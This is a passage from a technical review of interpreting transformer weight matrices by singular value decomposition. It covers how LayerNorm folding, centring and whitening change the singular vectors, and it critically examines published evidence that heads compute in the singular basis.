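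Three ways of storing the same function give three different answers:

| Gain | Stored matrix | Leading read direction of the stored matrix |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 3)$ | $\operatorname{diag}(2, 1)$ | First axis |
| $(1, 1)$ | $\operatorname{diag}(2, 3)$ | Second axis |
| $(2, 3)$ | $\operatorname{diag}(1, 1)$ | None, because the singular values are tied |

All the heads in a layer share one gain, so folding it into the weights changes all their query, key and value matrices. An OV matrix becomes $W_O W_V \operatorname{diag}(g)$, with the gain only on the read side. A QK matrix becomes $\operatorname{diag}(g)\, W_Q^T W_K \operatorname{diag}(g)$, because queries and keys both read the normalized stream.

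The gain acts on the inputs, but it also changes the write directions. Doubling the first column of the toy head to compensate for a halved input turned the head's leading write direction by 23°, from $(1, 0)$ to about $(0.92, 0.40)$. The gain can also tilt a head's read subspace, which a change of basis inside the head cannot do.

Folding the gain into the weights makes a head's read and write directions comparable. Without folding, $v_k$ is a direction in the stream after the gain, while $u_k$ is a direction in the stream the head writes to, before any gain is applied. The dot product $u_k \cdot v_k$ then compares vectors in different units, so we may not be able to tell from its sign whether a component reinforces or cancels what it read. The same problem affects comparisons between one head's write directions and a later head's read directions.

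### Folding and centring

Let $P = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$ be the matrix that subtracts a vector's mean, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones. If $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the coordinates of $x$ and $b$ a learned bias, a value matrix that reads through LayerNorm computes

$$W_V\,\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{s(x)}\, W_V \operatorname{diag}(g)\, P\, x + W_V b .$$

Everything except $s(x)$ is fixed, so it can go into the weights and biases. The TransformerLens documentation page *further comments* holds that it never makes sense to treat the gain and the following matrix as separate objects. It also recommends centring the matrices that write to the stream. Every later read subtracts the mean, so nothing downstream can use the part of a head's output along $\mathbf{1}$. With all these steps, the OV matrix is

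$$M' = P\, W_O W_V \operatorname{diag}(g)\, P .$$

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) prepares weights in this way before measuring the connections between components, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* breaks LayerNorm into the same steps.

Centring can turn a read direction by a large angle. For example, folding the gain $(1, 3)$ into the single row $(1, 1)$ gives $(1, 3)$, and subtracting the mean then gives $(-1, 1)$. Both rows give the same output for every centred input, because in two dimensions every such input is a multiple of $(-1, 1)$, for which both rows give 2. But the read direction has turned by 63°, and the singular value has dropped from 3.16 to 1.41. The order also matters, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it applies the gain. Centring the row before folding in the gain would give $(0, 0)$, and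 the head would appear to read nothing.

| Step | Effect on an OV matrix's SVD |
|---|---|
| Fold the gain | Changes the singular values and both sets of vectors |
| Centre the reading matrices | Removes the part of the read directions along $\mathbf{1}$, and can change everything else |
| Centre the writing matrices | Removes the part of the write directions along $\mathbf{1}$, and can change everything else |
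| Fold the normalization bias and the value bias | None |
| Centre the unembedding | None, and each token list keeps its order because all the scores shift equally |

In an RMSNorm model, the network can use the direction $\mathbf{1}$ like any other, so centring the weights would change what the model computes. The TransformerLens documentation therefore says to fold the gain but turn off centring for the reading matrices.

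The factor $1/s(x)$ can't be folded into the weights because it differs from token to token. It multiplies all coordinates equally, so it doesn't change the read and write directions, only how much each source token contributes, much as a change in attention would. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* notes that the factor doesn't affect the ranking of connections into a given component. Treating it as a constant is less safe when a circuit contributes much of the residual stream's norm, because the circuit then changes the factor that later layers apply.

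### The TransformerLens mismatch

The TransformerLens documentation doesn't explain why the library's default parameters reproduce Millidge and Black's 2022 results poorly. The most likely reason is preprocessing. `HookedTransformer`, the loader the tool was written for, folds the gain and centres the weights by default, while the procedure Millidge and Black described has no such step. One could check this by turning the options off one at a time and seeing when the 2022 token lists return.

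*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) changed the meaning of "default settings" by introducing a new loader, `TransformerBridge`, which leaves the weights as they are stored. With this loader, folding and centring require a separate call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The old loader still works in version 3, so two researchers who report using TransformerLens 3.0 with default settings may have decomposed different matrices.

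The guide to this option, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, recommends it for methods that project the stream onto the vocabulary, and says these methods give wrong results on raw weights. It recommends raw weights for checking a model's outputs against the original implementation. Folding changes those outputs only by rounding error, but centring the unembedding subtracts the same number from every token's score, which changes the scores without changing the predicted probabilities.

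A singular vector's token list also depends on the gain of the normalization just before the unembedding. Multiplying the vector directly by the stored unembedding skips this gain, which can change the list even if the vector is the same.

### The preprocessing for CLIP

Gentile and colleagues describe their preprocessing in the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts*. They multiply the gain into the query, key and value matrices, move the normalization bias into the corresponding biases, and then subtract means from the reading and writing weights. They leave out the division by $s(x)$ because it doesn't change the direction of the input. CLIP's image model applies a LayerNorm before every block and before its final projection, which justifies ignoring the direction $\mathbf{1}$ throughout.

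They also apply the final normalization to each singular vector, then subtract an average image embedding computed from the CC12M image dataset, before comparing the vector with text concepts. The descriptions in words therefore depend on data, although the decomposition does not. Because of the subtraction, flipping a vector's sign does not necessarily negate its scores.

In their comparison of CLIP before and after fine-tuning, they trained only the value and output matrices, so the gain was the same in both models. If fine-tuning also changes the gain, a comparison of the stored matrices will miss part of what the model learned.

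### Whitening the inputs

Folding accounts for the gain but still treats all inputs of the same length as equally important, including those that real text never produces. Whitening weights each direction by how large the inputs typically are along it. Let $C$ be the second-moment matrix of the inputs, which is the average of $x x^T over the inputs $x$ that reach a matrix $W$ on some body of text. We can write each input as $x = C^{1/2} z$, where $z$ is equally spread in all directions, so that $Wx = (W C^{1/2})\,z$. Decomposing $W C^{1/2}$ instead of $W$ then ranks components by their effect on typical data, and the squared singular value $\sigma_k^2$ is the average squared length of component $k$'s output.

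Take the folded matrix $W = \operatorname{diag}(2, 3)$ and suppose that the first input coordinate has a mean square of 9 and the second a mean square of 1, with no correlation between them. Then

$$W C^{1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The first axis again contributes more, accounting for 36 of the average squared output of 45, while the second axis accounts for 9. Keeping only the leading component of the plain SVD would therefore lose 80% of the average squared output, compared with 20% if only the leading component were kept after whitening.

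This is why people who compress language models use whitening. *LACE-SVD* (2026) points out that cutting off a plain SVD minimizes the error in the weights, while the harm to the model depends on its inputs. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) writes the average error in the output, up to a constant factor, as

$$\|(W - W')\,C^{1/2}\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left[(W - W')\,C\,(W - W')^T\right] ,$$

and shows that keeping the largest components of the whitened matrix makes it as small as possible for a given rank. *SVD-LLM* (2024) reports that a model compressed in this way could still produce complete sentences at a compression ratio of 60%, whereas ASVD, an earlier method, failed completely at 40%. But ASVD also rescales weights by activations, so this compares two kinds of data scaling and says little about the plain SVD. Nor does success at compression show that the whitened directions are easier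 to interpret.

Whitening also removes the ambiguity caused by the gain. In the example, both coordinates have a mean square of 9 after the gain $(1, 3)$, and the stored matrix $\operatorname{diag}(2, 1)$ times $\operatorname{diag}(3, 3)$ is again $\operatorname{diag}(6, 3)$. In general, an invertible change of input coordinates $T$ turns $W$ into $W T^{-1}$ and a square root $S$ of the second-moment matrix into $TS$, so the product $WS$ stays the same. Stored weights must be paired with activations recorded after the gain, and folded weights with activations recorded before it. Combining folded weights with activations recorded after the gain would count the gain twice.

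### Two read vectors for each component

When the inputs are correlated, whitening makes it less clear what a read direction is. Component $k$ measures the dot product of the original input $x$ with $r_k = C^{-1/2} v_k$. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) notes for *SVD-LLM* that converting back to the original inputs keeps the left vectors orthonormal but not the right ones.

For the same $W = \operatorname{diag}(2, 3)$ and input coordinates with mean square 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the whitened singular values are about 3.45 and 1.04. The vectors $r_1$ and $r_2$ point along $(0.37, 0.93)$ and $(0.74, -0.67)$, 110° apart. The typical input when the first component responds strongly points along $C r_1$, which has direction $(0.67, 0.74)$ and is 20° from $r_1$.

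Either $r_k$ or $C r_k$ could go through the unembedding. Tokens for $r_k$ describe what the component measures, and tokens for $C r_k$ describe what the stream tends to contain when the component is active. The vector $v_k$ is in whitened coordinates, so it is unsuitable for reading tokens. It also depends on which square root of $C$ we use. *SVD-LLM* uses the triangular Cholesky factor, while $C^{1/2}$ usually means the symmetric root. The two differ by a rotation, which changes $v_k$ but not $r_k$, the write directions or the singular values.

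### Which inputs, and which outputs

"Typical data" can mean several things for an attention head. Compression methods whiten a value matrix with its inputs at every token, but the head writes out an attention-weighted average of those inputs and may ignore most tokens. Computing $C$ from these averages lets one rank components by what the head writes.

The result also depends on whether we subtract the mean from the inputs. Suppose the first coordinate is always 5 and the second is equally often 1 and −1. The second-moment matrix is $\operatorname{diag}(25, 1)$, and multiplying $W = \operatorname{diag}(2, 3)$ by its square root gives singular values of 10 and 3. The first component is larger, but its output is constant, much like a bias. Subtracting the mean first gives the covariance matrix $\operatorname{diag}(0, 1)$, which assigns this component no weight.

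Whitening the inputs still measures output error by ordinary length, which treats errors in every output direction as equally harmful. *GA-SVD* (2026) also uses gradients to weight the output directions by how sensitive the model is to them. It gathers these statistics from text generated by an already compressed version of the model, so the singular vectors also depend on the compressed model.

### Choosing a matrix and reporting the choice

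Stored weights are the right choice for reproducing an analysis that used them. Folded weights are better for studying what a head *can* do, with centring if the model uses LayerNorm. Folded weights put the read and write directions in the same units, and they don't depend on a text sample or on how training happened to split the scaling between the gain and the matrix.

Whitened weights are useful for studying what a head usually does, but they can hide rare behaviour. If an input direction has size 10 at one token in 10,000 and is absent otherwise, its root mean square is 0.1, so whitening reduces the singular value of a component that reads it from 10 to 1. That component would then rank below one with a singular value of 2 whose input has a root mean square of 1, even though it writes a vector of length 100 when it acts. The choice of whether to whiten also matters for theory, since *Singular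 Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* relates trained singular vectors to whitened features.

For others to reproduce a set of singular vectors, a paper needs to state:

- the exact product it decomposed, whether stream vectors are rows or columns, and the software version and options that prepared the weights;
- whether it folded the gain, which matrices it centred, and whether it decomposed any biases together with the weights;
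- how it handled the final normalization when it read off tokens;
- for whitened weights, the text, the number of tokens, where it recorded the inputs, whether it subtracted the mean, and which of the read vectors it shows.

Publishing the singular values also helps. They don't depend on signs, on rotations within tied groups or on how the OV matrix is split, but folding and whitening usually change them. In the running example, they are 2 and 1 for the stored matrix, 3 and 2 after folding, and 6 and 3 after whitening. Readers could therefore detect a difference in preprocessing from mismatched values before comparing token lists. Matching values are weaker evidence that the preprocessing was the same, because the toy head kept its values of 10 and 5 when its first coordinate changed units.

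## Is there evidence that networks compute in the singular basis?

If the preprocessing and signs are fixed and the head's singular values are far apart, its singular vectors are well defined. The same is true of almost any random matrix, so this is no evidence that the network uses these directions one at a time. It might instead use other directions in the subspace they span, and then a token list for one singular vector would describe a mixture of the directions the network uses.

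Most published controls compare a trained matrix with a different matrix. Testing whether the singular basis is special requires comparing it with another basis for the same matrix, which researchers have rarely done.

### The random-matrix control of 2022

Millidge and Black found no themes in random Gaussian matrices, whose singular vectors point in random directions. This control shows that the singular vectors of trained heads differ from random directions, but not that they have clearer themes than other directions in the same head's subspace, because the random matrices changed the subspace as well as the basis.

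Suppose one direction in the 64-dimensional write subspace of a GPT-2 medium head has a clear theme. A random unit vector in that subspace typically has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$ with it, compared with about 0.03 for a random unit vector in the whole residual stream. So even random mixtures of the head's write directions should look more thematic than the vectors of a Gaussian matrix. Millidge and Black also found that a head often had one broad subject, with each singular vector covering an aspect of it, which makes this more likely. If most of a head's subspace relates to the topic of writing, a rotated basis would also give lists of tokens about writing.

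A better control would multiply the head's write directions $U$ by a random orthogonal $64 \times 64$ matrix $R$ and ask someone to compare the lists from $U$ and $UR$ without knowing which is which. Millidge and Black didn't report such a test. In the comments on their post, they accepted that the network might do its semantic processing along directions that combine several singular vectors, and that their method couldn't rule this out.

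### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a real language model in advance, so Gabriel Franco, Carson Loughridge and Mark Crovella built a small model in which they could observe these directions. Their paper, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (ICML 2026), covers only QK matrices.

Each of $N$ features in the model is a learned vector $w_i$ in $D$ dimensions. A token is a sum of features, each present with some probability and with a random strength between 0 and 1. The model has to recover the feature strengths from the token, which is easier if the feature vectors interfere little with each other. It also has to attend to the right tokens. The score between a destination token $r$ and a source token $s$ is $r^T \Omega s$, where $\Omega$ is the head's QK matrix. For each pair of features, the researchers set a target for how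 much the score should rise when the first feature is in $r$ and the second is in $s$.

With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features settled into ten pairs of opposites, one pair per dimension. Franco and colleagues then added a head that should attend only when $w_0$ was in the destination token and $w_1$ in the source token. After training, $\Omega$ had a single large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector aligned with $w_0$ and the right one with $w_1$, and both features became orthogonal to all the others. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to attend to, all 40 relevant features aligned with singular vectors.

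The most important pairs lined up first. In a run with four pairs, the first left singular vector reached its final position around step 1,500. The second kept moving until about step 4,000, and then the second feature abruptly became orthogonal to the first. The researchers attribute this to the attention task pulling singular vectors towards features while the reconstruction task pushes the features apart. Singular vectors are orthogonal to each other, so they can match several features only if those features are nearly orthogonal too.

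The alignment also appeared across five random seeds, with 10 to 30 features and with head dimensions from 4 to 10. It held with rotary position encoding when the researchers decomposed the distance-zero matrix. When a head had more pairs to attend to than dimensions, the least important pairs shared the last singular component, but most of the other components still matched one pair each.

### Detecting a feature and representing it

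The first theorem in the paper explains the case of a single pair, with feature $x_1$ in the destination token and $y_1$ in the source token. Let $C_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^T$, summed over all features that can occur in destination tokens, and define $C_Y$ in the same way for source tokens. The trained QK matrix is then

$$\Omega^\star = \alpha\, (C_X^{-1} x_1)(C_Y^{-1} y_1)^T ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. The matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors point along $C_X^{-1} x_1$ and $C_Y^{-1} y_1$. The inverses are whitening factors, which correct for directions that many features share. If the features are isotropic, meaning that they cover all directions equally, $C_X$ and $C_Y$ are multiples of the identity and the singular vectors point exactly along the features.

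In general, the singular vector is a detector for the feature and can point in a different direction. Suppose there are two destination features, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$C_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_X^{-1} x_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

which has the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$. This is 37° away from $x_1$, but it is orthogonal to $x_2$, so the head can respond to the first feature and ignore the second. A token list for this singular vector could therefore be misleading about the feature itself. Multiplying the vector by $C_X$ recovers the direction of $x_1$.

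The theorem assumes more than its informal statement suggests. In the informal version, the target score is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. A score of the form $r^T \Omega s$ usually can't match that target exactly when there are more features than dimensions, so the formal version uses target scores from a head that already has the rank-one form above. The proof shows that training recovers this target and no other matrix. The whitening factors come from how the researchers constructed the target.

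### Unevenly spread features

Real features are far from isotropic. To measure this, Franco and colleagues write $C_X = \frac{N}{D}(I + E_X)$, where $\|E_X\|$ is zero for isotropic features and grows as they become more uneven. Their second theorem bounds the angle between the leading singular vectors and the features:

$$\sin\angle(u_1, x_1) < \frac{\tau}{1 - \tau}, \qquad \tau = 4\|E_X\|\|E_Y\| + 2\|E_X\| + 2\|E_Y\| ,$$

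and the same for $v_1$ and $y_1$. If both sides are equally uneven, this bound falls below 1, and so excludes any angle at all, only when $\|E_X\|$ is below about 0.11. For GPT-2 Small, the researchers estimated values between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. They used the 24,576 directions of a sparse autoencoder at each layer as stand-ins for the true features. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for GPT-2.

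To test larger values in the toy model, they fixed the features, stretched them along a random direction until $\|E_X\|$ reached 50, and trained only the head. The mean cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, and multiplying the singular vectors by $C_X$ improved the match considerably, as the first theorem predicts.

A cosine of 0.75 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers compared each feature with whichever of the ten singular vectors matched it best. A random direction in ten dimensions has a cosine of about 0.61 with its best match in any orthonormal basis. The test also involved four pairs of features, and if a head had the right four-dimensional subspace on each side but a random basis within it, orthogonal features would score about 0.78. So we can't tell from this result whether the individual singular vectors were right or only their span.

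### Sparse attention scores

To look for alignment in real models, the researchers tested one of its consequences. Each singular component contributes $c_k = \sigma_k (u_k^T r)(v_k^T s)$ to the score. If components match pairs of features, and a head attends to a token because of a few features, then a few components should supply most of the score. The paper calls this sparse attention decomposition. Since the softmax depends only on differences between scores, the researchers decompose the score of the attended token minus the average score of the others. They measure sparsity with

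$$S = \frac{\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_k |c_k| \right)^2}{\frac{1}{n} \sum_k c_k^2} .$$

Four contributions of 2 each give $S = 1$, the largest possible value, while contributions of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.25, the smallest possible for four terms. In the toy model, $S$ fell during training for token pairs that contained relevant features, and stayed much higher for pairs that contained none.

The first real model tested was Pythia-160M, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. Franco and colleagues used one prompt from indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test in interpretability research. In the prompt, Simon and Andrew are at a restaurant and Simon gives a basketball to someone, so the model should answer "Andrew". Across 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the task, the average $S$ fell over training, much as in the toy model. By the end, 1 to 4 singular components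 were typically enough to reach the full relative score. Some heads did not become very sparse, and the researchers suggest this may be because those heads involve more features. For GPT-2, they used 128 IOI prompts with varied names, templates and objects, and again most heads needed few components.

The fall in $S$ is better evidence of sparsity than the count of components, which can make a score look sparser than it is because contributions can be negative. If the contributions are 10, 9, −8 and −7, the total is 4 and the first component alone exceeds it, so the count is 1 even though $S$ is 0.98, close to its maximum.

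The largest contributions in Pythia often came from components with some of the smallest singular values, so it is hard to attribute the sparsity to a few dominant singular values. These components are also the least stable if QK spectra decay like the OV spectrum that Millidge plotted, which is a reason for caution about their individual vectors.

A sparse score also doesn't have to come from a feature. The researchers note that some singular vectors may align with "cone directions", directions that many features share.

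### What the rotation control leaves open

To check that the spectrum wasn't responsible for the fall in $S$, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated $U$ and $V$, leaving the rank and singular values unchanged, and recomputed $S$ for Pythia. The fall disappeared, so the directions of the singular vectors relative to the tokens matter.

Like the Gaussian control of 2022, this control compares a trained matrix with a different matrix whose orientation is random. That second matrix gives different attention scores, and there is no reason for it to favour the token that the original head attends to. The comparison therefore leaves open whether the trained matrix would look equally sparse in another basis.

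When components have tied singular values, we can change the basis without changing the matrix. Take two QK components with singular value 10, and suppose the destination token has dot products 3 and 0 with the two left vectors, while the source token has 2 and 0 with the right ones. The contributions are 60 and 0, and $S$ is 0.5, the minimum for two terms. If we rotate both sets of vectors by 45°, the dot products become 2.12 and −2.12 for the destination, and 1.41 and −1.41 for the source. The contributions are then 30 and 30, so $S$ rises to 1 while the total score stays at 60.

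A test on a trained head could rotate the left and right vectors of each near-tied group together many times and compute $S$ for each rotation. If the original vectors gave a lower $S$ than nearly all the rotated ones, that would be evidence for the individual vectors and not just for the group's subspace. The calculation should include the small off-diagonal terms that rotation creates when the tie is not exact.

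The stored query and key matrices also provide a baseline for the whole head. They split the score into 64 terms, $(W_Q r)_k (W_K s)_k$, which add up to the same total as the 64 singular contributions. If the singular terms were no sparser than these, it would be hard to argue that the head computes in the singular basis. The result depends on the stored split, so it would be worth repeating the comparison with several random splits of the same QK matrix.

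### Pairs of equal importance

The theory also doesn't cover equal nonzero singular values. The first two theorems deal with a single pair of features, so the trained matrix has only one nonzero singular value. The third, which explains why a second pair becomes orthogonal to the first, assumes $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2$.

In the experiments with several pairs, Franco and colleagues always gave the pairs different targets:

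| Experiment | Target scores |
|---|---|
| 20 pairs in 50 dimensions | 26, 25, 24, … down to 7 |
| Robustness and anisotropy tests | 24, 21, 18, 15 |
| Rotary position encoding | 24, 18 and 15, plus one position-dependent pair at 21 |
| More pairs than head dimensions | Declining in steps of 1 |

These targets separate the singular values by design. Some gaps are fairly narrow, since 26 and 25 differ by only about 4%, close to the average step in the spectrum Millidge reported. But no run, including those in the appendices, used equal targets.

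Suppose two pairs of orthonormal features have the same target. The ideal QK matrix is then a multiple of $x_1 y_1^T + x_2 y_2^T$, and any shared rotation of the two pairs gives an equally valid SVD. The features would still be real, because the model needs them to reconstruct its inputs, but we could no longer identify them from the QK matrix.

One could test this by training the four-pair toy model with the average target kept at 19.5 while the spacing between targets shrinks from 3 to 0, using many seeds at each step. For each trained head, one would match features to singular vectors one to one and record the cosines between them, along with the principal angles between the subspaces that the two sets span. If alignment depends on the gaps, the cosines should fall as the spacing shrinks, while the principal angles stay near zero.

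The cosines might stay high even with equal targets, because training never hits its targets exactly and may miss by a different amount for each pair. These differences would separate the singular values. If they were large compared with the stray scores between features of different pairs, the SVD could still find the individual features. Repeating the experiment with different training lengths would show how much the result depends on these errors.

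### Learned masks over singular components

This theory of alignment covers QK matrices, and none of it applies directly to OV matrices. The proof of the first theorem uses a softmax over scores, whereas an OV matrix writes vectors into the residual stream. Interpreting singular vectors through token lists has worked best on OV and MLP matrices. Millidge said that he had never succeeded in applying this method to QK matrices, which he thought was because attention often performs syntactic operations. *From Weights to Concepts* justifies using the SVD on OV matrices by the fact that singular vectors are the directions a matrix amplifies most, which is true of any matrix.

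Areeb Ahmad, Abhinav Joshi and Ashutosh Modi studied all three kinds of matrix in *Beyond Components*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper on GPT-2 Small. They first added the biases to each matrix as an extra input coordinate, then decomposed it and gave every singular component a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusted only the masks, to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[ p \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{M}} \right] + \lambda \sum_k m_k ,$$

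where $p$ and $p_{\mathcal{M}}$ are the next-token probabilities of the full and masked models. The first term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) rewards masks that preserve the model's predictions, and the second rewards masks that switch components off. In a QK matrix, a mask value of 0 deletes the component. In an OV or MLP matrix, it replaces the component's input with the one from a slightly altered prompt that has a different correct answer.

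They used three tasks: IOI, completing a date range with a later year ("greater than"), and choosing "he" or "she" for a named person.

| Task | Components switched off | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 70% / 79% | 77% |
| Greater than | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | 33% |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 75% / 77% | 86% |

The pronoun result is impressive, since about 3% of the components nearly preserve accuracy. Ahmad and colleagues describe the impact on all three tasks as small, but this is hard to reconcile with a 33% exact match on the date task, even given that many years are acceptable answers.

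A few active components would also be enough if the model used only a small subspace for each task, whatever the basis. The masks can only switch singular components on or off, so they can't show whether fewer components would be enough in a rotated basis. The paper reports that the learned masks beat the largest components and "random SVD baselines", but none of its tables gives the numbers. If the random baseline means randomly selected singular components, it tests the selection of components and not the basis. A direct test would be to train masks on rotated versions of the same matrices, or learn the rotation together with the mask, and compare how many components each basis needs for the same KL divergence.

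### One function spread over several components

The detailed results in *Beyond Components* are mixed, but two of them fit the idea that each component has its own function. In the QK matrix of head 6 in layer 9, which helps copy names in the IOI task, the seventh component adds an average of 3.52 to the scores of names and subtracts 4.44 from those of verbs. These numbers describe the whole component, so the arbitrary signs don't affect them. In head 9 of layer 6, the second component gives its highest score to the year's last two digits in every prompt of the date task.

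In head 1 of layer 9, however, six components give their highest scores to the same digits in 73% to 100% of prompts. The researchers interpret this as redundant encoding by several orthogonal directions. The same pattern would appear if the head detected the digits along a direction that doesn't line up with any singular vector, because the SVD would spread that direction over several components.

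The OV results for pronouns include a clearer case, head 9 of layer 10, whose two leading components both promote "her" and "she". The average inputs for "he" and "she" prompts differ by 0.925 along the first read direction and by 0.753 along the second. A single direction between them, 39° from the first, would capture a difference of $\sqrt{0.925^2 + 0.753^2} \approx 1.19$, so neither singular vector best describes what the head reads for this task. The singular values are 9.15 and 7.87, so a near-tie probably did not cause the split. The components may still do different things on other text.

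In head 7 of layer 9, the two leading singular values are only about 4% apart, at 9.23 and 8.87. Ahmad and colleagues associate the first component with "they" and "their" and the second with "he" and "his". By the earlier formula, a perturbation with a coupling of 0.05 would rotate the pair by about 8°, and a coupling of 0.18 would rotate it by 22.5°. Within this plane, the difference between "he" and "she" inputs lies 16° from the second read direction. A randomly rotated basis would have an axis at least that close about a third of the time, so this match is weak evidence for the singular basis. The separate token lists for "they" and "he" are more suggestive, but Ahmad and colleagues don't compare them with lists from a rotated basis.

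Another component, the largest in head 7 of layer 11, has a singular value of 22.07 and a token list full of feminine words. But its average activation is almost the same for "he" prompts (0.755) as for "she" prompts (0.774), and its mask is nearly zero. A large singular value and a clear theme are therefore not enough to show that a component distinguishes gender. The near-zero mask also doesn't show that the model doesn't need the component, because the altered prompt supplies nearly the same activation.

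Ahmad and colleagues also intervened on the components they linked to pronouns. They replaced each activation with its average for the opposite gender, optionally amplified the resulting change, and added it to the final residual stream.

| Amplification | "He" predictions changed to "she" | "She" predictions changed to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

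The directions can clearly change the prediction, but the flip rates are perfect only with amplification. These rates have an obvious explanation: the added vectors raise the score of one pronoun relative to the other, and enough of any vector with that effect would do the same. Testing whether the basis matters would require applying the same intervention along rotated directions, at the same strength. Swapping the activations of a whole tied group wouldn't help, because the total change would be the same in every basis.

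The researchers acknowledge that they lack a formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to meaningful subroutines, and that using fixed singular vectors restricts what the masks can find.

### MLP matrices

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026) applies the SVD to the MLP projection matrices of the GPT-2 family. It describes each singular component as a "detector–effector unit", in which one singular vector detects an input pattern and controls the strength of a paired output vector. It estimates how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction.

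The paper presents this as a faster alternative to sparse autoencoders and other models trained to imitate part of a network. It reports efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude, with no approximation of the weights. These advantages don't favour the singular basis over its rotations, because a rotated set of vectors, with the corresponding middle matrix, also reproduces the weights exactly and takes little more computation. Evidence for the singular basis would have to show that a prediction's causes are concentrated in fewer units in that basis than in rotated ones.

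Millidge and Black compared the singular vectors of MLP matrices with the weights of individual neurons. They found that the neuron weights usually gave mixed token lists, whereas roughly 70% to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in later blocks had clear themes. This comparison is more relevant than the Gaussian control because both sets of vectors come from trained weights. However, Millidge and Black judged the neurons informally, and a varimax rotation of the singular vectors would be a stronger alternative to test against.

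They also labelled 960 singular vectors by hand, the first 40 from each of the 24 MLP input matrices in GPT-2 medium. Themes were more common in later layers. Within a matrix, themes were rare for the first vector, most common in the middle of the 40, and less common towards the end. Automatic labelling with GPT-3 did not reproduce this pattern by rank, which they called a major inconsistency.

Results for attention heads don't automatically carry over to MLP layers, because an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron between its two matrices. Suppose that function sets negative numbers to zero, and two singular components of the input matrix contribute 3 and −2 to the same neuron. Together they produce an output of 1. Separately, they would produce 3 and 0, which add up to 3. An MLP input component can therefore have a clear token list without having a separate effect on the layer's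 output. The components of an OV matrix don't interact like this, because their outputs add once the attention weights are fixed.

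## Which interpretive claims survive these ambiguities?

The claims "the head's largest singular value is 10" and "the head's leading write direction points towards fire" can come from the same decomposition, but flipping a sign affects only the second. The table shows which common kinds of claim hold under each of the four freedoms. Here $M = W_O W_V$ is the OV matrix, $x$ is an input, $t$ is a token's row of the unembedding, and $G$ is the invertible matrix that changes how a head is split into factors. Rescaling means measuring the stream's coordinates in new units and adjusting the weights to match, as folding the normalization gain does.

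| Claim about | Sign | Rotation in a near-tied group | Head reparameterization | Rescaling of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The size of a singular value of $M$ | Survives: it is positive by definition | Survives: the values barely move when the vectors turn | Survives: $M$ is the same | Changes: lengths depend on units |
| The meaning of one singular vector of $M$ | Survives if it covers both token lists | Fails: other vectors in the group fit as well | Survives: $M$ is the same | Can change: the SVD finds other directions |
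| Which side of a vector is "positive" | Fails: the routine picks the side | Fails: a half turn swaps the sides | Survives if a rule based on $M$ fixes the sign | Can flip: the rule may use another entry |
| The subspace of a group | Survives: $v$ and $-v$ span the same line | Survives: the vectors turn inside it | Survives: $M$ is the same | Can tilt |
| One coordinate of a value vector | No effect: no SVD involved | No effect: no SVD involved | Fails: $G$ mixes the coordinates | Survives: $W_V$ compensates |
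| The length of $W_V x$ | No effect: no SVD involved | No effect: no SVD involved | Fails: $G$ can stretch it | Survives: $W_V$ compensates |
| The length of $W_O W_V x$ | No effect: no SVD involved | No effect: no SVD involved | Survives: $G$ cancels | Survives folding, but not new output units |
| The singular vectors of $W_V$ alone | Each pair can flip | Near-tied vectors can turn | Fails: $G$ can produce any basis of the read subspace | Can change |
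| The score $t^T M x$ that a head gives a token | No effect: no SVD involved | No effect: no SVD involved | Survives: $G$ cancels | Survives: the units cancel |

The claim in the last row is the safest, because $t^T M x$ is part of what the network computes. But there is one such value for every pair of input and output tokens, or about 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Singular vectors compress these values into a form a person can read, and this compression introduces the sign and rotation ambiguities.

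As for the first row, a singular value's size is well defined once the units are defined, but it doesn't measure importance. In deletion experiments by Staats and colleagues, some of the smallest singular values mattered more than those in the middle of the spectrum.

A common kind of attention plot weights each token by the length of its value vector, which depends on how $W_O W_V$ is factored. Elhage and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by $\|W_V x_j\|$ to show how large a vector the head moves from each token, because a head often attends to a default token with a small value vector when no source token matches. Replacing $W_V$ with $G W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O G^{-1}$ leaves the head's output unchanged but can reorder these lengths. Suppose two tokens have the values $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and $W_O$ preserves lengths. With $G = \operatorname{diag}(1, 2)$, the value vectors have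 lengths 3 and 4, although the head still writes vectors of lengths 3 and 2. Using $\|W_O W_V x_j\|$ instead avoids the problem.

### Eigenvalues and the copying score

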